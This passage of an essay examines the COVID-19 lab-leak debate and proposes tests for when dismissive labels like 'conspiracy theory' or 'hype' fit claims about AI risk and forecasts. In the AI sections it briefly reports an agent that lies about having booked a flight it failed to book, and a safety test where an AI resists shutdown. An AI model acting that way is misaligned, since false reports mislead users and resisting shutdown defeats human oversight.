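*Framing the Origins of COVID-19* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2020), a survey experiment from the same spring, randomly assigned 1,071 Americans to read about a natural origin, a "Chinese conspiracy", both or neither. The "conspiracy" article mixed the versions. It said that the Wuhan laboratory did research on offensive biological weapons, that the leak might have been accidental or deliberate, and that poor safety had probably led to an accidental outbreak of a human-created virus. If the article persuaded readers, the experiment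 could not show whether they had come to believe in a weapon or a careless laboratory.

From February to May 2021, Facebook went beyond labelling and removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It adopted this policy "following consultations with leading health organizations", as quoted by Bahry. The ban didn't cover the suggestion that a natural virus had escaped by accident, though people often remember it as broader. Still, users who heard that Facebook was removing claims about a laboratory origin might not have known which ones were allowed. Deleting a post also leaves readers nothing to examine, whereas they can still look into a claim that has only been labelled a conspiracy theory.

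### The change of opinion in 2021

In March 2021 a joint study by the WHO and China called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". Bahry says team members whom China had approved pressed for this conclusion. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not think the assessment had been extensive enough.

In May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover both "remain viable". One signatory, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, later led one of the main studies supporting a natural origin at a Wuhan market. So a scientist could ask for an investigation of the leak theory without favoring it. On May 26, President Joe Biden told the intelligence agencies to "redouble their efforts" to find the virus's origin, and Facebook dropped its ban the same month. In June, the comedian Jon Stewart got cheers on American television for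 pointing out that the new coronavirus had appeared in a city with a coronavirus laboratory.

According to Perry, the hypothesis became respectable because the consensus shifted, without any new evidence. Casadevall and colleagues wrote in mid-2020 that a laboratory origin was more like a conspiracy theory than an accepted scientific possibility, mainly because people were then talking about deliberate engineering. They later wrote that scientists became more willing to consider it once the discussion turned to a lapse in safety. Casadevall and colleagues still thought the evidence for a leak was largely circumstantial.

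Suppose a reader in early 2020 thought there was a 30 percent chance that the virus came from a lab accident, then lowered the estimate to 3 percent after seeing several articles call the idea debunked. On learning that the articles had debunked only the claim that the virus was an engineered weapon, the reader should go back to about 30 percent. Jumping to 90 percent because the press had been wrong would also be a mistake. The US intelligence agencies' review in August 2021 did not settle the question: five favored a natural origin, one favored a leak and three were undecided.

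Chinese officials kept using the label. In 2021 their embassy in London accused the makers of a British documentary of promoting a "conspiracy theory", and in January 2025 their embassy in Washington again urged people to "stay away from conspiracy theories". The Chinese government has an obvious interest in the answer, and it controls much of the evidence that could rule out a leak if none occurred.

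### The virologists' defence

In January 2023, 156 virologists defended their field in *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023). They asked scientists, the public and public figures to limit speculation that can become "fodder for misinformation and conspiracy theories". They said unfounded accusations against Chinese laboratories would damage the US-China partnerships that help detect new diseases. They feared that hostile hearings in Congress could lead to laws restricting useful research and make people distrust science even more.

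False stories about the virus, such as the one about the stolen Canadian bioweapon, did spread quickly, and there is some experimental evidence that such stories did harm. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, people who read the "Chinese conspiracy" article, alone or combined with the natural explanation, became less willing to take precautions such as wearing masks and keeping their distance. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do, and because the article included biological weapons, the result doesn't show that talking about an ordinary accident has this effect.

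Scientists have also faced abuse. In the Associated Press report *Fauci's diary shows he thought Covid could be man-made*, Neergaard and Swenson (2026) describe Fauci as still a target of vitriol years after the pandemic. They link the vitriol to anger over mask mandates and other policies, so speculation about the laboratory can't be the only cause. In July 2026, more than 150 scientists signed a public letter asking Congress to stop what they called "witch-hunts".

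Bahry replied to the virologists within three months. He mainly objected to their statement that most virologists had been "open-minded" about the origin, which he considered a denial that the early dismissal had happened. He argued that scientists who want the public's trust should admit the mistake. He also found that Goodrum and colleagues had cited the microbiologist David Relman in support of a natural origin, although Relman had written that nobody could confidently rule any of the scenarios in or out.

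Both sides may be right about the risks they describe. A scientist who worries that a rumor will lead to abuse has a good reason to speak carefully in public and to rebut the false parts, but that worry is no reason to think the rest is false. In February 2020 the *Lancet* signers could have defended their Chinese colleagues against the worst accusation by condemning the bioweapon story, while adding that nobody yet knew whether there had been an accident.

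### Trust in scientists

Bahry says that the early dismissal "did great harm to public trust", but he gives no measurement of it. In *Outsciencing the scientists*, Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues (2023) surveyed 7,000 people in seven European countries in December 2020 and found that those who distrusted scientists were more likely to believe in a laboratory release. They measured trust by whether people thought scientists in their country were competent, honest and working in the public interest.

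About a fifth of the respondents, 1,364 people, believed someone had deliberately released the virus from a laboratory. After allowing for differences such as age, education and politics, their odds of trusting scientists were 0.43 times those of other respondents. For example, if 40 percent of similar people without the belief trusted scientists, about 22 percent of the believers would.

This correlation can't show that dismissing the lab-leak hypothesis damaged trust. The survey took place before opinion changed in 2021, so respondents couldn't have been reacting to it. People who already distrusted scientists may have been more willing to believe in a deliberate release, or the belief may have made them distrustful. Something else, such as hostility to the government, could have caused both. The 0.43 correlation is also for belief in a deliberate release, and people who suspected an accident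 may have been quite different.

Many respondents who distrusted scientists still cited scientific research to explain their views, and some thought that political and economic interests controlled that research. An undisclosed conflict of interest like Daszak's could well confirm such a suspicion. Researchers could measure the effect by tracking the same people's trust before and after they learned about the letter, and comparing it with the trust of a similar group who never heard of it. They would also have to separate this effect from those of the many other disputes of those years. The White House, for instance, blames a "massive uptick in public distrust" on officials who changed their advice about masks.

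### The evidence for a natural origin

Other coronaviruses have reached people from animals. SARS passed from bats to civets to people, and MERS came to people from camels. One study of 411 bat samples from a small area of China found 24 coronaviruses, four of them close relatives of the COVID virus. People living near bat caves in China have had antibodies to related viruses, which suggests that people can catch such viruses outside a laboratory.

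The best-known evidence concerns Wuhan's Huanan market, where traders sold live wild animals. Worobey and colleagues argued in 2022 that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and that samples containing the virus clustered in the corner with most of the wildlife stalls. In 2023 another team found genetic material from raccoon dogs, one of the species scientists suspect of passing on the virus, at a stall there. This is good evidence that the animals were present, but it doesn't show that they had the virus.

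Bahry thinks the clusters may come from where people looked. Officials suspected the market from the start, so they searched for patients with links to it and in hospitals close to it. Inside the market, they sampled the stall associated with raccoon dogs ten times in early January alone, but sampled blood outside a beef stall only once. About 7.7 percent of all samples tested positive. If every sample from both stalls had that chance, the beef stall would have had a 7.7 percent chance of a positive result and the raccoon dog stall about a 55 percent chance of at least one, even if both were equally contaminated.

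Worobey and colleagues had already argued in their 2022 paper that such bias was unlikely to explain where the patients lived. The bias also can't explain the first patients doctors noticed. On December 29, 2019, before the search began, hospital staff realized that four patients admitted with pneumonia all worked at the market. The virus was clearly spreading there. But an infected person could have brought it in, and Chinese scientists who took the samples have suggested that the crowds amplified an outbreak that started somewhere else.

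### The evidence for a laboratory accident

The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses and handled some of them at biosafety level 2, where accidents are more likely than at stricter levels. Laboratory workers elsewhere have caught SARS. According to an unverified newspaper report, some of the institute's staff fell ill before the outbreak, which would be important if they had COVID rather than flu.

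Supporters of the leak theory often point to the virus's furin cleavage site, a short stretch of protein that helps it enter cells and is unusual among its closest relatives. Casadevall and colleagues reply that other natural coronaviruses have such sites, including two that infect people. They knew of no evidence that the institute had worked on a virus closer to SARS-CoV-2 than the ones already found in animals. They also thought a leak would require several unlikely events in a row: the right virus in a sample, successful growth in the laboratory and a failure of containment. As they admit, natural spillover requires several unlikely events too, so what matters is how likely each chain of events is relative to the other.

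Each side also has to explain a coincidence. If the virus came from an animal, it's surprising that it appeared in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, and if it came from the laboratory, it's surprising that doctors first noticed it among workers at a market selling wildlife. If a leak made the outbreak's location ten times as likely, and natural spillover made the market cases ten times as likely, the two would cancel out. Much of the technical dispute about sampling is about how large the second number should be.

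Better evidence could still settle the matter. A nearly identical virus in farmed animals, or in blood stored before the autumn of 2019, would favor a natural origin. Laboratory records of such a virus, or proof that a researcher had COVID before December 2019, would strongly favor a leak.

### The assessments of 2025

The CIA announced in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the agency had "low confidence" in this conclusion, which suggests that the evidence is inadequate, inconclusive or contradictory. The agency had no new intelligence and had reanalyzed what it already knew about the virus and China's laboratories. It said that both origins "remain plausible". The Department of Energy had earlier favored a leak, also with low confidence, and the head of the FBI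 had called one "most likely". The agencies probably share much of their information, so their conclusions shouldn't count as three independent findings.

The WHO's advisory group, which had met for about three and a half years, reached a different conclusion that June in its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). According to WHO's announcement, the group found that the weight of the available evidence "suggests zoonotic spillover", meaning infection from an animal, either directly from bats or through another species. In *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that the origin could not be known for certain until more data became available.

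According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the laboratories' work and safety, but China had provided none of this. Tedros told reporters that "all hypotheses must remain on the table", Global News reported.

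The WHO's experts and the CIA disagree less than the headlines suggested. The experts lean toward an animal origin and the CIA toward a laboratory origin, but neither claims to know. The experts relied mainly on published science, most of which concerns the virus and the market. The CIA could also consider secret information about the laboratories, which outsiders can't check.

### Official claims of a proven leak

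American officials have made much stronger claims than the CIA did. On June 18, 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Her office's *Press Releases 2026* (ODNI, 2026) calls the research "widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak". Many scientists don't hold that view, and its popularity would be poor evidence for it anyway.

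In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) compared the claims with the 67 documents. None identified a virus from the NIH-funded research that had become SARS-CoV-2, or contained an intelligence assessment that the research had caused the pandemic. One document, a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, found that the Wuhan institute had the equipment and experience to modify coronaviruses. Even U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has investigated the Wuhan research for years, reported that this assessment did not conclude that the virus had been engineered or had leaked.

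Gabbard also accused Fauci of steering the intelligence agencies toward a natural origin. The documents show that he recommended scientists for them to consult. But one official questioned whether to accept a policymaker's suggestions, and others rejected him as an outside reviewer because he would seem to have a conflict of interest. Even if Fauci had dictated the assessments, so that readers had to ignore them, that would not be new evidence that the virus came from a laboratory.

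In July Paul released more than a thousand pages of Fauci's diary before a Senate hearing. He quoted an entry from January 26, 2020, in which Fauci wrote that the first infection had no connection to the market. Tuquero notes that Paul omitted the rest, where Fauci called the market an "amplifier" and wrote that the virus had still jumped from animals to people somewhere. At the hearing, Fauci invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination more than 100 times. These refusals to answer don't help to locate the first infection, and Neergaard and Swenson reported that there was no new scientific information supporting a leak.

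The White House web page *Covid 19 Origins*, which presents a leak as the virus's true origin, argues that if there were evidence of a natural origin, "it would have already surfaced." But the search for the bat ancestor of SARS took more than ten years, and China has withheld the records of animals sold in Wuhan. The same argument would also rule out a leak, because after six years nobody has produced an infected researcher or a stored sample of the virus from before the outbreak, and China has withheld the laboratories' records too.

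## When a dismissive label is justified

Nobody can investigate every startling claim, so people need a quick way to reject most of them. Suppose a newspaper's fact-checking desk receives 200 such claims a week, two of them true. A proper check takes five hours and the staff have 40, so they can check eight. If they choose the eight at random, they will find a true claim about once every three months. If they first take a two-minute look at each claim, and this removes nine-tenths of the false ones and a quarter of the true ones, about 21 claims remain. The staff then have time to check six of them, and will find a true one every two or three weeks. The quick look loses some true claims for good, but the desk still finds far more of them than it would without it.

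Asking a question also takes less effort than answering it. In *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes how believers can exploit this. No account of an event is complete, so they can always find a gap or a puzzling detail, which the philosopher Brian Keeley calls "errant data". When critics explain one detail, believers raise another. Eventually the critics lose patience, and the believers accuse them of hiding something.

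Refuting a false claim can also give it a bigger audience. If 5,000 people have seen a rumor, a newspaper refutes it to a million readers, and only 1 in 100 of them comes away believing it, the refutation has created 10,000 believers, and the newspaper would have done better to ignore the rumor. Ignoring it no longer helps once millions of people have heard it.

A dismissive label lets people who have no time to check a warning, even quickly, rely on someone else's check. That is reasonable only if someone did check the warning and could say what they found.

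### Six tests

A person who uses a label should be able to name a specific defect in the claim, because a listener can't know what to check from the word "hype" alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) name such a defect in the idea that professionals are rapidly adopting AI in risky ways. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that figure included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

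A dismissive label also needs evidence of the defect apart from disagreement with the conclusion. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, the journalist George Pitcher (2026) calls the alarm about AI a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism", a description that readers can't test. But he also alleges that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill everyone. A researcher could test this by comparing the dates of such warnings with the amount of news coverage. Coxon's resignation doesn't fit the pattern, because OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the same day, but one exception can't refute it.

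Before using a dismissive label, a critic should have answered the strongest version of the claim. In 2020, evidence against an engineered virus did not rule out a laboratory accident. A good argument that AI won't kill everyone by 2027 doesn't refute the claim that there is a 10 percent chance of it by 2036.

Failed predictions are a reason to use a dismissive label mainly when the people who made them ignore the failures. The summary of science writer Philip Ball's article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) states that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. The forecasts that researchers collected in advance don't support such a broad claim. AI experts underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it, although company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

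A label also needs stronger support when wrongly dismissing the warning would do serious harm. Boudry uses a comparison from the evolutionary psychologist Randolph Nesse to explain why people evolved to suspect plots too readily. A good smoke detector gives some false alarms because missing a fire is much worse. The same reasoning applies to anyone deciding whether to ignore a warning, and the rule about costs and losses from the pandemic gives the threshold.

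Finally, the critic should be able to say what would make them withdraw the label. Like Harris, Boudry observes that believers can rescue a conspiracy theory from any evidence by adding people to the plot. As a rule of thumb, Boudry suggests giving up a theory once it can survive only if the plotters are extraordinarily clever and powerful. A critic who calls every new AI result more hype similarly lets no evidence count against the label.

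The answers don't add up to a score. A critic who can't name a defect, or has no evidence of one, shouldn't use the label even if the claim is false. High stakes raise the standard of evidence for using a label but don't rule it out.

### Four claims

| Test | 5G causes COVID ("conspiracy theory") | A company's claim for its AI product ("hype") | Superintelligence within a few years ("hype") | AI warnings are a corporate plot ("conspiracy theory") |
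|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific defect | Radio waves can't create a virus | Test scores don't show performance at work | The dates depend partly on companies' reports about themselves | The plot would need too many outsiders |
| Separate evidence | Severe outbreaks without 5G | The buyer's own trial | Some, but only about the dates | Worries that predate the companies |
| Strongest version answered | Yes | Yes, if the trial is fair | No | No |
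| Failed dates without revision | No answer | Depends on the seller | No | No answer |
| Cost of a wrong dismissal | Huge, but very unlikely to arise | Small | Possibly enormous | Rules that favor the largest firms |
| What would withdraw the label | Repeated experiments showing the effect | A successful trial | AI that improves itself without people | Documents showing coordination |
| Verdict | Justified | Justified if the trial fails | Not justified | Justified only against a secret agreement |

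COVID is an infection, and 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, can't create a virus or spread one. Boudry mentions a rumor that COVID doesn't exist and that someone invented it to hide the symptoms of 5G. A stronger version would be that 5G weakens the immune system and makes infected people sicker. Big cities tended to get both 5G and COVID first, so early outbreaks and 5G coverage overlapped on maps. Ecuador had no commercial 5G service in the spring of 2020 and still had one of the worst early outbreaks in Latin America.

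The 5G theory includes no dated predictions, so it has no failed forecasts. If the theory were true, switching off phone masts might have saved millions of lives. Those stakes alone would favor taking it seriously, but the other evidence makes the chance that it is true negligible. The word "conspiracy" fits only the versions that allege a cover-up, and the rest can simply be called false.

Suppose a company says its AI agent can resolve 90 percent of a shop's customer calls, and cites a high score on a standard test as support. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan makes the general objection that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products are useful. The shop could give the agent 200 of its past calls. If the agent resolves 124 of them, or 62 percent, the true rate for such calls is probably between 55 and 69 percent, and the shop can fairly call the claim hype. The company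 might reply that it meant only simple calls, such as those about lost passwords, but that is a different claim, which the shop could test the same afternoon.

The shop should also look at the worst failures. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that an AI system can do a task well on average and still fail worse than any person would. Their example was a system that gets distracted while booking a flight to Paris, fails to book it and then lies about having done so. Wrongly dismissing the agent would cost the shop some months of savings, and the shop could still buy it later.

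A dismissive label is harder to justify for the forecast of superintelligence, even though critics can point to specific defects in it. Several of the methods behind the *AI 2027* team's November update extrapolate from what Anthropic reports about itself, including its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may be too optimistic. Because these methods rely on the same source, they support a 2027 date less strongly than the same number of independent methods would. This is a reason to be less sure of the date, but superintelligence could still arrive in 2030.

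The team's dates have moved a great deal. In their joint statement of November 2025, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. In their update a year later, they expected much faster progress. But a team that revises its dates in public is not ignoring the evidence.

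Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 manifesto, which predicted AGI by 2027, also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions in June 2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. These results make "hype" a poor reason to stop examining the forecasts of superintelligence, though they don't show that the forecasts are right.

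Some critics give a reason along with a dismissive label. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport begins by claiming that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Readers can examine that claim and accept or reject it without relying on the label "fairy tale".

Whether "conspiracy theory" is a fair label for the plot theory depends on the version. If the theory alleges a secret agreement to frighten the public, Boudry's rule counts against it, because the plotters would have to include competing companies, independent academics and the employees who gave up money to speak. But the label doesn't answer the version in O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), in which technology leaders present themselves as the only people who can keep superintelligence safe, because they could do that without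 any secret agreement.

The theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising rarely comes with dates, but it has consequences that people can check. If the warnings were only advertising, companies should avoid acting on them when doing so would cost them a lot. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement. The delay is some evidence that the warnings are more than advertising, and the evidence is stronger if the delay is long and costly. Anyone who says the delay is also publicity should explain what a sincere company would have done differently.

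### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify attention to an unlikely danger, anyone can demand attention by imagining one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces it to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed as a dialogue. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless a passer-by hands over five dollars. Suppose the number is 10³⁰ and the passer-by puts the chance that the threat is real at 1 in 10²⁰. The average loss from refusing is 10¹⁰, or ten billion, lives, so the passer-by should apparently pay.

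One reply is that the mugger can easily inflate the number of people threatened. If a threat to a thousand times as many people is at most a thousandth as likely to be real, the expected loss stops growing. Philosophers disagree about whether probabilities should always fall that fast.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give another answer, which they call "many muggers". The passer-by is thinking about one remote possibility only because the stranger mentioned it. Someone equally powerful might save just as many people if the passer-by *keeps* the five dollars. With no evidence for either story, the two cancel out. They no longer cancel when there is evidence for one and none for the other, so people can't ignore every unlikely danger. A smoke alarm, for example, is evidence of a fire, and a homeowner can't dismiss it by imagining an equally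 likely fire that would start only if someone checked the kitchen.

Many dangers are also far more probable than those in a Pascal's mugging. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of about one in a million. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, nearly four thousand times that. The AI experts' median was 3 percent. If these estimates are anywhere near right, AI risk is too probable to be a Pascal's mugging. With 8 billion people alive, even a 0.38 percent chance means an expected loss of about 30 million lives, not counting future generations.

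In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no one has good reason to trust estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits using physics and records of thousands of small impacts, but no similar record or theory exists for extinction caused by AI. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, a listener would ask for their evidence, and the number alone shouldn't count for more when the subject is AI.

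They argue that a good record on other questions can't fill the gap. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that she never gives any event a probability below 1 percent. The second forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet the two forecasters' scores will barely differ, because so few of the forecasts are about very unlikely events. Under a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of showing that the better forecaster scored better.

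That is a strong argument against relying on a particular figure such as 0.38 or 3 percent, but it is not evidence that the true probability is negligible. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of justification is greater for those who propose restrictions, because governments that restrict people's freedom owe them a justification. This is persuasive against a proposal to stop AI development, but much less so against cheap measures such as safety tests.

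Even a large danger may not justify a particular action. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a post from April 2026, focuses on the chance that an action would avert the harm. If the risk is 10 percent and a donation lowers it by one part in a trillion, the donor is still relying on a tiny probability. The discussion of the post treats what governments should do as a separate question, since a law could change the risk much more than one donor can.

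A warning therefore doesn't deserve unlimited attention just because the catastrophe it describes would be enormous. There has to be some evidence that favors this catastrophe over the many others people could imagine, and the proposed precaution has to reduce the risk enough to be worth taking. The stranger in the street offers neither such evidence nor such a precaution. A safety test in which an AI system resists being switched off provides some evidence, though people can disagree about how much.

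### Skepticism without labels

Narayanan and Kapoor's main work on AI shows how to doubt a forecast while still engaging with it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it also counts as "normal". Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organizations and laws adapt. The paper argues that each stage can only happen so fast, so the large effects on society should take decades even if models improve quickly. Their later guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

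"AI as Normal Technology" argues that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent, and that people will probably stay in control. It recommends resilience, which means preparing institutions to respond to harms they can't foresee. It also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence could do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer predictions that could count against them. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply for the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no particular reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were not talking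 about biological limits, because human ability includes the tools people use, even AI. To be a fair test, the prediction would have to specify which tools the human team may use, because otherwise every improvement in AI could also count as an improvement in the people.

Their view is hard to test with news about new models. They told readers who were disappointed by GPT-5 not to count it as support for their view, or to count a breakthrough the next day as evidence against it. This follows from their theory that people adopt technology slowly, but it means that few near-term events could refute them. The exception they name in the guide is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They write that this would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong. In 2025, they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's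 recent speed-up makes that position harder to maintain, although people still direct the research.

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. Both the skeptics and the enthusiasts expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, both were proved wrong within a year. They also agreed that companies should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check AI systems, and nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

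The philosopher Dan Williams accepts more of the forecast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides it into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. He accepts the direction of each claim but doubts the speed and scale. Change this large within a few years would be the fastest in human history, so the forecast needs unusually strong evidence.

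Williams affectionately uses the word "crazy" but doesn't substitute it for an argument. The essay appeared days after a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams cites this proof and the forecasters' record as reasons to take the other side seriously. Williams thinks a responsible skeptic doesn't deny what AI can already do or assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy.

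Williams knows of no decisive argument against the forecast, so skeptics have to allow that it might be right, and governments should take that possibility into account. The best skeptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and the transformation more gradual. If a change expected in three years takes twenty, governments have more time to prepare but still need to do so. Someone who had dismissed the forecast as hype could easily miss this, because "hype" doesn't distinguish a forecast that expects a change too early from one that is wrong about the direction of change.

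### What people who warn can do

People who warn of a danger can make a dismissive label harder to justify by giving critics a date and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will have shut down a national power grid for a week. They should also give their reasoning for the probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask of all forecasts that governments might use.

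Disclosing interests, as Coxon did, lets listeners decide from the start how much weight to give a warning. A financial interest that comes out later, as Peter Daszak's did, can make people doubt even the sound parts of a statement.

Warners also have an interest in persuading people, which can tempt them to emphasize whichever danger is most persuasive. The Centre for Future Generations and two partners tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From catastrophic to concrete*. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper recommends building support around everyday concerns. That is fair if the campaigners share those concerns. If they talk about jobs mainly to win support for measures against extinction, critics will have some reason to accuse them of a hidden agenda.

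Saying in advance what would change one's mind also helps. The scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecast lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. When AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April 2026, it gave its reasons only afterwards. Some were measurable, such as faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI would need to manage before it could replace a company's programmers. He cut it from a task that takes a person three years to one that takes a year, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been sensible, but readers could have judged it better if he had said beforehand what would impress him.

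When a forecast or method fails, the people responsible should say so as prominently as they presented it. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that their original way of predicting automated programming had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, grades all of them in the following edition. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Readers of its nine predictions for 2027 can therefore see that slightly more than half of the earlier ones did not fully come true.
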